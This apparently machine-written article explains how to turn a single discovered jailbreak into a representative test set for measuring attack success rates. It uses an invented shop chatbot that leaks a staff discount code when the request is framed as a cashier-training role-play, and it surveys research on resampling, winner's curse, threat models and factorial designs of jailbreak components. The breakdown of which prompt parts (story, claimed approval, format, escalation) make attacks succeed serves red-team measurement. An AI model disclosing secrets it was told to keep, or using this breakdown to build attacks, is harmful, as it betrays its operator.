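# Turning a discovered jailbreak into a representative test distribution

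## What one working jailbreak shows, and what it leaves unknown

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI language model to do something its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Companies look for jailbreaks before and after they release a model, mostly through red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Users find many more on their own. A single working jailbreak proves that the model can fail in this way, but it gives almost no information about how often the model fails. To learn that, a tester needs a population of prompts and a test distribution, which is a stated rule that gives each prompt its chance of being selected. Building such a rule from a few discovered jailbreaks is a survey sampling problem as much as a computer security problem.

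### The shop assistant

The online shop in this example is invented, as are all its numbers below. It runs a chat assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, contains a staff discount code and an order never to reveal it. The target system consists of the model, the system prompt, the settings and any message filters, and changing any of these creates a different system to test. The base request is the forbidden request in its plain form, here a customer asking for the staff code, and the assistant refuses it. A tester then puts the same request inside a role-play about training a new cashier, and the reply contains the code. This role-play version of the request is a jailbreak.

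A person, a program or another language model has to judge whether a reply counts as a failure. The shop's rule is simply that the reply must contain the real code. A plausible code that the model invented does not count, though a careless judge would count it. The rule is much harder to write for most harmful requests, and judges make mistakes.

Suppose the tester now sends the cashier prompt 100 times, each time in a new conversation, reads every reply and finds the code in 60 of them. Testers usually summarize such results as an attack success rate (ASR), which has two common meanings. As a share of attempts, the shop's ASR is 60 percent. As a share of base requests, where a request counts as broken if any attempt breaks it, the ASR is 100 percent, because the tester tried one base request and broke it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026)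 points out that published ASRs generally have the second meaning, although the name suggests the first. The choice can greatly change the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to the older model Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. None succeeded in their baseline test. When they collected 100 replies to each request and counted the request as broken if any reply was a success, the ASR was 50 percent, or 100 percent with a judge that only checked for refusal phrases.

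Even careful disclosures can blur the difference between prompts and responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the number of prompts. Users receive responses, and an outside reader cannot calculate what share of the 1,640 were harmful.

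### Existence and frequency

The tester's transcript supports an existence claim, that this target system can reveal the code. A frequency claim gives the rate at which the system reveals it in a stated population of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction between red teaming as an "existence proof" and red teaming as measurement.

One good example is close to conclusive evidence for the existence claim. Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence as a ratio. If a testing procedure raises a false alarm 1 time in 100 on a system that cannot produce the forbidden output, then a reproduced failure is about 100 times more likely on a system that can. A run without failures hardly changes the odds, since a system that rarely fails would usually give a clean run too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the practical point that a red team that finds nothing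 has not shown that the risk is low, and that the team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds all affect what it finds.

A test result that includes one failure proves that the system can fail, but the same result can favor a lower estimate of how often it fails. Suppose a tester runs 520 independent prompts and sees one failure. By Kaur's formula, this result favors a failure rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of nearly seven, because at 1 percent the tester should have seen about five failures.

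Whether a decision requires knowing the failure rate depends largely on how much harm one failure can do. If anyone who sees the staff code can use it and post it online, a single leak does the damage, so the shop should take the code out of the system prompt today, without waiting to measure how often it leaks. The shop does need a rate to judge whether last week's model update made leaks rarer, or whether a filter that also blocks some honest customers is worth having.

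Decisions to release a model often fall in this second group, and for these Kaur ties the amount of evidence needed to how harmful an error would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and initially thinks failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely. They should ask for 915 prompts without a failure before approving the model, or 9,204 if both rates are ten times smaller. These counts assume that the prompts are independent, which rewordings of one jailbreak are not.

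### The same prompt, sent again

A language model writes its reply one fragment of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce the code on one try and a refusal on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely fragment.

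Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the quantity that a tester needs here, the elicitation probability. For a fixed prompt x and an unwanted behavior B,

p(x) = the probability that one reply, drawn from the model's replies to x, shows B.

A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time, but p(x) can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The tester estimates it by sending x many times and taking the share of replies that are failures. For the cashier prompt, 60 leaks in 100 reruns give an estimate of 0.6, though with sampling error alone the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

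The same request often gets different results on different runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open-weight models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one verdict (refused, partly answered, answered) over the 20 runs. Some of this variation was noise in the judge, and some of it persisted at temperature 0.

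Many requests also have a very small chance of getting a harmful reply, which a single try will nearly always miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when given one try at each, at temperature 0. When they drew 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Both studies used small models, far behind the strongest current ones, so the percentages should not be applied to stronger models, but any model that samples its replies can show the same pattern.

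A single retest after a repair is therefore weak evidence. If the shop rewrites its system prompt and sends the cashier prompt once, it had a 40 percent chance of getting a refusal even without the repair. Five refusals in a row would be stronger evidence, because without the repair they would happen only about 1 percent of the time.

Reruns also have to be real samples of the target's possible replies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so a hundred reruns differed only because of small irregularities in how the server batched its work. As a check, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of reruns. A result near 1 is reassuring, while a low one is a reason to check the settings, although short stock refusals can repeat word for word even when the sampling is sound. Temperature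 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies either. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. Replies were identical 98.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even when measured properly, the shop's 60 percent applies only to one exact string of text sent to one target system. It is not the success rate for role-plays about cashiers in general, let alone for customers who try to get the code. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request, with no attempt to attack, could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If the tester replaced the cashier with a warehouse trainee, the figure might be 5 percent or 90 percent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N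 Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives every base request its own success probability and treats that probability as depending jointly on the attack, the target and the judge. Rerunning the cashier prompt another thousand times would narrow the range around 0.6, but it would not show the shop how often similar prompts succeed.

### Prompts that a search turned up

The tester found the cashier prompt by looking for something that worked, so its first success can overstate how reliably it works. Suppose an automated tool tries 1,000 different prompts on the assistant, once each, and every prompt has an elicitation probability of 2 percent. About 20 will get the assistant to leak the code. In a list, those 20 would look like jailbreaks that work every time, but only luck separates them from the other 980. Each still has a 2 percent chance on a retest, and if the tester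 retries all 20 once, there is about a two-in-three chance of no leaks at all.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of experiments, says that effects "chosen for being large tend to overestimate the true effect", because noise helped make them large.

Real searches try a mixture of weak and strong prompts. Let 990 of the 1,000 prompts have a 2 percent chance and the other 10 a 60 percent chance. The first pass then yields about 26 successes, 20 of them from weak prompts and 6 from strong ones, and a retest of those 26 succeeds about 15 percent of the time. The general formula for the average retest rate of the prompts found is

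E[p²] / E[p],

where E is the average over all the prompts that the search tried. This is never lower than the plain average E[p], so searching does turn up better prompts than picking at random. It reaches 100 percent only if every prompt works either always or never. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, supply the direct evidence: text prompts that had succeeded once in their search succeeded on only about 30 percent of 100 reruns at temperature 1.

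This bias is easy to remove. The tester ends the search, freezes the prompt, draws fresh replies and computes the rate from those alone, leaving out the success that led to the discovery. The 100 reruns of the cashier prompt meet this condition. But choosing among prompts after the reruns brings the bias back. If the tester reruns each of the 20 lucky prompts ten times and reports the one that leaks most often, that prompt has a 98 percent chance of showing at least one leak, which gives an apparent rate of 10 percent or more when the true rate is 2 percent. The tester needs another fresh batch of replies to estimate the rate of a prompt chosen this way.

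In May 2026, Monteuuis and colleagues studied this problem because, in their experience, jailbreaks with high published success rates often fail on a second try. They give an anecdote about prompts that worked in 5 of 10 attempts, although the method behind them had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 80 percent. They then tested four attack methods on five open-weight models. ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a success required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. For one method, it fell from 96 to 80 percent.

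This drop disappeared in a control that ran the judge at temperature 0, and Monteuuis and colleagues attribute all of it to randomness in the judge rather than inconsistency in the target models. Their result is mainly about unstable verdicts, so the reruns by Hughes and colleagues are better evidence on whether the models' replies are unstable.

The Qualcomm paper also tests a stricter search rule, which accepts a prompt only after it draws a harmful verdict on ten submissions in a row. Prompts found this way had success rates 12 to 30 points higher under the ten-verdict test. The rule makes sense for someone who wants dependable jailbreaks, but it is a poor basis for measuring risk. A prompt that leaks the staff code 60 percent of the time would pass ten in a row only 0.6 percent of the time, and the shop would want to know about it.

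Monteuuis and colleagues also call published ASRs "systematically inflated", which looks too strong. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports rebuilding published attacks from their papers. The reproduced rate was higher than the published one for 16 attacks and lower for 14, with an average gap of 5.7 points in either direction. However, rerunning a whole attack may also mean repeating its search and its way of counting, so a published rate can reproduce well even when the individual prompts behind it do not.

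### From seed prompt to rate

The cashier prompt can now serve as a seed prompt, the discovered jailbreak from which a tester builds a test set. The tester first defines the population of prompts and the exact rate to estimate for it. Next, the tester works out which parts of the seed can vary, changes them to generate variants, and checks how much of the population those variants cover. The tester then draws prompts by a fixed rule, sends them to the unchanged target system, has the judge score the new replies, and calculates the rate with its margin of error. Finally, the tester compares the test prompts with customers' actual conversations.

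## Choosing the population that the rate describes

How often the shop's assistant leaks the staff code depends on which population the tester counts, so a leak rate is meaningless unless the tester names that population. The cashier prompt, sent word for word, gets the code 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that customers held 200,000 conversations with the assistant in November, that 200 of these were attempts to get the code, and that 6 attempts worked. The assistant then leaked the code in 3 percent of attempts. In 4 other conversations it gave the code to someone who had only asked about discounts, so it leaked the code in 10 of the 200,000 conversations, or 0.005 percent.

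Published refusal rates often come with little information about the population of attacks they describe. In a post about its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot tell from that phrase which attacks the set contains or how they were chosen, so they cannot apply either figure to attacks outside the set. The problem is common in AI testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In that review, 27 percent of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning that their makers took examples that were easy to get, as testers do when they collect the jailbreaks they happen to find.

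### Estimates and target quantities

Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number a study produces, from an estimand or target quantity, the number in the population that the study is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65 percent of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40 percent of those on standard care. These rates describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the treatment will help other patients is about a target quantity, the survival rate in some wider group, and it depends on whom the trial enrolled. Calling the treatment "superior" also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, when side effects and cost may matter too.

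The tester's 60 leaks in 100 reruns likewise give a good estimate of the elicitation probability for the exact cashier prompt, but not of the average over all role-plays about staff training.

*New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. It separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that universe. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark when there is only weak evidence that they differ across the wider universe. NIST lets evaluators choose either measure but asks them to state which one they chose. A wider margin of error does not correct for an unrepresentative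 sample, which a list of successful jailbreaks usually is.

### The parts of a threat model

In computer security, a threat model states what attackers want and what they are able to do. Chouldechova and colleagues turn this into a definition of the target quantity, which they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

M = (s, D, C),

where s stands for the success criteria, D for a distribution over base requests, and C for the conditions under which the attacker works.

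For a given base request, the success criteria s assign 1 to any reply that really is unwanted behavior and 0 to any other. Chouldechova and colleagues call s an "oracle" because testers can rarely consult it directly. If the rule comes from a company policy, s could be the verdict of an expert on that policy, which the judge in the test only approximates. The shop's rule about the real code needs no expert. A rule can be precise and still be bad, as in the paper's example of a rule that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

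The distribution D sets the probability of selecting each base request, and the requests in a benchmark should be a sample from it. The shop has only one base request. If the system prompt also contained wholesale prices, the shop would have to decide what share of the test requests should be for the prices and what share for the code.

The conditions C cover everything else about the attack, such as the jailbreak method, the number of tries, and whether the attacker developed the jailbreak on the target system or on a different model. These conditions can change the rate greatly. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent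 of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

For an attacker who gets one reply per request, the three parts lead to this target quantity:

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

Here P is a base request, τ is the jailbreak that turns it into a full prompt, and L(τ(P)) is one reply from the target system L. So α is the probability that a base request drawn at random from D, put into the jailbreak and sent once, gets a reply that counts as a failure. The shop has only one base request, so all the variation comes from the jailbreak, and the shop has to say how the tester draws τ. If the tester draws τ at random from a stated set of variants, α is the average elicitation probability over that set.

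Chouldechova and colleagues argue that meeting two requirements is enough to make a comparison of two ASRs valid. Conceptual coherence means that the two target quantities are comparable and that comparing them would support the intended claim. A trial that reported two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other would fail this requirement, however many patients it had. Measurement validity means that each ASR is a sound estimate of its target quantity. The tested requests have to represent D, and the judge has to agree with s closely enough, because a judge that makes more mistakes on one system than another can make two equally safe systems look different.

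If the shop compares October's leak rate for rewordings of the cashier prompt with November's rate for role-plays of all kinds, the comparison is incoherent because the two rates describe different populations. If it uses rewordings in both months and the November judge also counts codes that the model made up, the comparison is coherent, but the November measurement is invalid because made-up codes aren't leaks.

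A comparison can favor one system even when both receive the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that the earlier models should be expected to score lower for that reason. The rates therefore describe prompts aimed at Astra's predecessors, and Astra's lead would probably be smaller on attacks designed against each model separately. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps to show that Astra did more than memorize its training attacks, but those prompts were still aimed at older models.

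Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison, since a search for failures doesn't have to produce a measurement. The shop needs to choose a population as soon as somebody divides successes by attempts and quotes the result.

### Four populations for the shop

The narrowest useful population consists of rewordings of the seed prompt, which keep the story about training a new cashier and the request for the code. A rate for this population shows whether a repair did more than block one exact string.

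The attack family is wider and contains every prompt that uses the same strategy as the seed prompt. The shop might describe that strategy as "a role-play in which telling someone the code is part of staff training". Prompts in the family could have the trainee working in the warehouse or on the phones. Someone has to decide whether a role-play about a forgetful manager also belongs, and the tester should write that decision down before seeing any results.

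Even with a clear boundary, an attack family has no single success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack in which one language model repeatedly refines a prompt against another. They tried nine configurations, combining three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds of refinement, and ran each on 100 harmful requests to the small model Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded on 69 percent of the requests and the average configuration on 39.7 percent, while at least one configuration succeeded on 88 percent. A second attack family, based on a cipher, had a wider gap between best and average on the same model. The best of its 36 configurations succeeded on 81 percent of the requests and the average on 16 percent, while at least one succeeded on every request.

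Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three figures. Readers also need to know how much weight the average gives each configuration. The 39.7 percent average weights all nine equally. In the same data, the average for an attacker who always used three rounds would be 59 percent. The shop also has to choose weights, for example by giving cashiers, warehouse trainees and phone staff equal shares of the test prompts.

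A population of jailbreak attempts needs a source and a date, because there is no list of all possible jailbreaks and nothing determines how often each should appear in a sample. The shop could use every attempt that customers made in November, or every entry in a contest with a prize for extracting the code. Contest entrants probably try harder than customers, so the two rates would differ. Either rate could go out of date when a new trick spreads online.

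Deployment traffic is the widest of the four populations. It includes the honest customers, who send nearly all the messages and sometimes trigger a leak by accident. Prompts taken from real traffic do not automatically represent it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described one of its test sets as "representative of production data". The Astra card describes these benchmarks more narrowly, as representing "challenging examples from production data", and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The set was built around cases that existing models were handling badly. To estimate a rate for all traffic, the shop would need a random sample of its customers' conversations.

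The table gives an invented rate for each population, with a statement that the rate would support and one that it would not.

| Population | Rate | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the cashier prompt | 35% | "A randomly drawn rewording of the cashier prompt gets the code 35 percent of the time." | "Role-plays get the code 35 percent of the time." |
| The attack family | 12% | "A staff-training role-play, drawn by our written rule, gets the code 12 percent of the time." | "Jailbreaks get the code 12 percent of the time." |
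| All jailbreak attempts by customers in November | 3% | "Of the conversations in which customers tried to get the code in November, 3 percent revealed it." | "An attacker who keeps trying has a 3 percent chance of getting the code." |
| All deployment traffic in November | 0.005% | "In November, one conversation in 20,000 revealed the code." | "The assistant withstands 99.995 percent of attacks." |

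The shop should choose the population that matches its decision. To compare two repairs, it can use rewordings or the attack family, because the tester can rebuild the same test after each change. To predict how many leaks will occur next month, it needs the rate for traffic.

One rate does not convert directly into another. Suppose 25 of November's 200 attempts were staff-training role-plays. At a 12 percent success rate, they should account for 3 of the 6 successes. But this holds only if customers' role-plays resemble the ones the tester drew, and they may not, because customers may all have copied the same popular prompt.

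### One reply or the best of 392

Even for a fixed population, the rate depends on how the tester combines several replies to one base request. Let p be the elicitation probability for a given request. The two most common target quantities are

one reply per request: E[p]

best of K replies: E[1 − (1 − p)^K],

where E is the average over the base requests, and the K replies are independent. "Best" is from the attacker's point of view: a single failure breaks the request.

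Two imaginary assistants show how far apart these can be. Each faces 100 base requests. Assistant A has a 1 percent chance of failing on every request. Assistant B always fails on one request and never on the other 99. With one reply per request, both have an expected ASR of 1 percent. With 392 replies per request, B stays at 1 percent, while A rises to

1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98.

The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89 percent for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31 percent for an established rival. Their method sends the unchanged request eight times under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, for 392 replies in total. A scoring model then picks the most promising reply for the judge. The rival method searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and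 it got only one reply per request, after 500 search steps. As the calculation for assistant A shows, a request with a 1 percent chance of success per reply would almost certainly count as broken after 392 replies and almost certainly not after one. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from the two figures which method is more effective. They suggest that a fairer test would also give the rival 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

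They also reran the experiment with 49 replies per request under each combination of settings. On the 13B model, about 20 percent of single replies succeeded under nearly all settings except the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, however, rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which made the model less like assistant B and more like assistant A. On the smaller 7B model, single replies also succeeded more often at higher temperatures, so the settings themselves can matter somewhat.

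Repeated tries can also make a jailbreak look better than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request but giving the baseline, the plain request without a jailbreak, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat at the very high temperature of 2.0, and it succeeded on 83 percent of the 160 requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88 percent with this model, and most of the others on less than 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between the baseline and the best jailbreak is not reliable. But a method that needs 50 tries to succeed on 60 percent of requests has not been shown to beat sending the plain request 50 times.

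Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the older model Vicuna-7B, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 percent of 50 requests, using up to 25 replies for each. A fixed science-fiction template succeeded on 32 percent with one reply. When they allowed both methods up to five replies, the template succeeded on 66 percent and the rewriting method on 16 percent. The change also cut the rewriting method from five searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. They advise testing the plain request with the same settings and number of replies as the attack, and reporting a single-try baseline alongside it.

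Papers don't name these rates consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests for which at least one jailbreak succeeds, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak across all requests. In the first experiment by Maple and colleagues, these rates would be 88 and 69 percent. The second rate also tends to be too high if the tester picks the best jailbreak and measures it on the same requests, an effect known as the winner's curse.

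OpenAI's card for Astra uses both ways of counting. On one set of prompt injection tests, OpenAI averages over individual queries and reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of them. In its tests with adaptive attackers, who change their approach based on the model's answers, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Both rates are useful, but they are not directly comparable.

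The shop can delay choosing which rate to report by storing every prompt, reply and verdict separately, along with the attempt number. The tester can then use the same data to calculate the rate per attempt and the rate for any number of attempts up to the number recorded. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies lacked this detail.

### Base requests that break no rule

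A rate of harmful replies also requires base requests that a model should refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested answered between 31 and 52 percent of them, depending on the model, and the figure reached 80 to 94 percent in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading.

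Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80 percent, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They compared each of the ten requests in the category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the ten asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material for particular groups, so a model could answer "yes" without writing any. In the sample replies that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. Chouldechova and colleagues examined only this category closely, so their counts do not give the share of invalid requests among all 160.

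The 83 percent from plain resampling comes from the same 160 requests. It is still a good reason to compare jailbreaks with a baseline, because the jailbreaks were tested on those requests too, but it overstates how often the model gave forbidden help.

One remedy is to keep only requests that are unambiguously harmful. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such questions, including how to make chemical or biological weapons. Attacks succeeded less often on it than on three older benchmarks. Vague requests may have inflated the older rates, or developers may train their models hardest against requests about weapons, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. *ClearHarm* also covers only the gravest requests, so a rate measured on it is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed for ordinary fraud or harassment.

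Similar doubts apply to claims that a model is weaker in one area of harm than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that benchmark authors rarely match the difficulty of requests across areas, so one area may get a harder test than another. They consider the comparison reasonable if the requests for each area come from users' actual conversations, because the rates then describe how the system behaves in use.

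The shop's single base request is valid because the system prompt explicitly forbids revealing the code. To enlarge the set, a tester might add "Do employees get a discount?", which the assistant may answer freely. If the judge counted any helpful answer as a failure, the measured rate would rise even if the assistant never revealed the code. To prevent this, the tester can write next to each base request what a reply would have to contain to break the shop's rule, and drop the request if no reply to it would break the rule.

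## Separating the parts of a jailbreak that can vary

Besides a request for the staff code, the cashier prompt contains a story, a claim that the manager approves, a layout for the answer and a particular choice of words. The tester does not yet know which of these make the assistant leak the code. To find out, the tester splits the seed prompt into factors, which are parts that can change separately, and lists the alternatives, or levels, for each factor.

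| Factor | In the cashier prompt | Another level |
|---|---|---|
| Base request | The staff discount code | Wholesale prices, if the system prompt held them |
| Persuasive strategy | A role-play about training, with the manager's approval | A plea for sympathy |
| Wording | The tester's own sentences | The same story in other words |
| Format or encoding | An answer laid out as a training sheet | An ordinary reply |
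| Language | English | Spanish |
| Conversation length | One message | The same story over four messages |
| System settings | The shop's normal temperature | Temperature 0 |

### Factors that hide other factors

Testing a base request with and without the jailbreak around it shows how much the jailbreak adds. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent, so the rate without a jailbreak was already about 59 percent of the rate with one. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may recognize the format of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains.

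One prompt per combination may not be enough, however well written, because a test with one prompt per language could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language. The best evidence for this comes from a study of political neutrality, not jailbreaks. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested every combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, with ten differently worded neutral prompts for each. It measured where a model's neutral text fell between its own arguments for and against a position. Differences among the ten prompts accounted for 88 percent of the variance, while language alone accounted for 1 percent and its interaction with topic for another 6 percent. The split was the same at temperature 0, so random sampling of replies does not explain it. The percentages may be quite different for jailbreaks.

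Translation creates the same problem, since it changes the wording along with the language. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), Mondal, Mamta and colleagues crossed 300 harmful requests with six persuasive strategies and four Indian languages, using machine translation. The attack success rate was highest in Bengali for two of the five models, in Hindi for two and in Marathi for one. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good safety training, because a model that writes poor Punjabi may fail to give a usable answer to a harmful request.

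Conversation length also combines two factors, the number of messages and their order. *SoK* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks spread over several messages, compares a direct request with two longer conversations of similar length. The conversation that escalated step by step toward the harmful request succeeded more often than the direct request on all four models. The one without escalation did about as well as the direct request. If the tester spreads the cashier story over four messages and the leak rate rises, the cause could be the order of the messages rather than their number.

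System settings can change the results even when the prompt stays the same. When Larsen raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which verdicts flipped between runs rose from 5.1 to 23.6 percent. Settings belong to the target system, so the shop should fix them at the values its customers get. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that testing more items, prompt variants and repetitions averages out their variation, but no number of tests at one temperature shows what would happen at another, so settings need separate treatment. The paper also requires all variants to measure the same thing, so each of the shop's variants must ask for the staff code, and the rule for what counts as a leak must stay fixed.

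### Removing one part, then crossing them all

The quickest way to see whether a part matters is to remove only that part and rerun the prompt. Suppose the tester does this in turn with the story, the manager's approval and the training sheet. The model leaks the code in 60 of 100 replies to the full prompt, 55 without the approval, 56 without the sheet and 3 without the story. The tester would conclude that the jailbreak depends almost entirely on the story.

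That conclusion is wrong, as the tester discovers by running all eight combinations.

| Story | Approval | Sheet | Leaks in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 60 |
| yes | yes | no | 56 |
| yes | no | yes | 55 |
| yes | no | no | 8 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 |

The story alone gets the code only 8 percent of the time. It needs either the approval or the sheet, and because either one is enough, removing just one of them hardly changes the success rate. Adding one part at a time to the plain request would also mislead the tester, since no single part succeeds more than 8 percent of the time.

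Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. With the story in place, adding the approval raises the leak rate by 5 points if the sheet is there and by 48 points if it isn't, so the interaction is

(60 − 55) − (56 − 8) = −43 points.

Changing one part at a time would be enough if the parts did not interact. To find out whether they do, the tester needs a crossed design, which tests each version of one part with each version of the others.

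In real jailbreaks, parts can also strengthen each other. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided four role-play templates into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. They tested all eight combinations on four open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Each of these two parts had a larger effect when the other was present, so testing each alone would have understated both. Summing the two increases would count their joint effect twice. Adding the persona to both parts raised compliance by another 12.4 points. These figures are averages that weight every model, benchmark and template equally, and each measures the effect of a whole block of text, not of personas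 or scenarios in general.

Another comparison in the same study shows how a second factor can change unnoticed. Across two benchmarks, the models refused between 41 and 99.4 percent of plain requests, but at most 10.4 percent of requests inside the role-play templates. For three of the four models, however, the plain requests came with a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so the drop reflects both changes. Chowdhury and colleagues report this difference, and they kept the system message the same throughout the test of eight combinations.

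### From factors to a test distribution

The factors and their levels determine which prompts are possible. To turn them into a test distribution, the tester gives each combination c a weight w(c), which is its chance of selection. The weights add up to 1, and the rate that the test estimates is

R = Σ w(c) p(c),

where p(c) is the elicitation probability for combination c, averaged over its wordings if it has several.

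The leak rate calculated from the same 800 replies depends on how the tester weights the eight combinations in the table. With equal weights, it is 23 percent. Four of the combinations lack the story, so they fall outside the attack family as the shop defined it. If the tester gives those four no weight and the other four equal weights, the rate is 45 percent. A tester who thinks that most attackers simply ask for the code might give the plain request 85 percent of the weight, the story alone 10 percent and the full prompt 5 percent, which makes the rate 3.8 percent.

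The result depends on how the tester lists the levels even when all levels get equal weight, which looks neutral because nobody has to defend a particular number. With two layouts, a training sheet and an ordinary reply, each gets half of the draws. If the tester lists "training sheet" and "training form" separately, that kind of layout gets two thirds. The MLCommons benchmark uses 24 requests for each of its 11 kinds of harm, so in a plain average defamation counts as much as weapons of mass destruction. This makes sense for comparing kinds of harm, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often users receive unsafe replies, because users do not ask about all 11 equally often.

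A full grid soon becomes too large to test. Three job roles, two levels each for approval and layout, ten wordings, four languages and three conversation lengths make 1,440 combinations, or 144,000 replies at 100 reruns each. The tester can estimate R by drawing combinations at random according to their weights and sending each once. Amayuelas and colleagues did something similar within their grid. They had 125 possible prompts for each topic and stance, and drew ten for each model and language. The tester needs to test every combination only for the few factors whose interaction matters for a decision.

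### Two measures for a grid of configurations

Attack methods have settings too, and a configuration is one combination of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, whose results showed earlier that an attack family has no single success rate, propose two measures to publish alongside the ASR of the best configuration. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average one:

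VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if all configurations work equally well and close to 1 if the best is far above the average. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of base requests that at least one configuration breaks:

UC = |⋃ S(v)| / |P|,

where P is the set of base requests, S(v) is the set that configuration v breaks, and the union ⋃ runs over all tested configurations.

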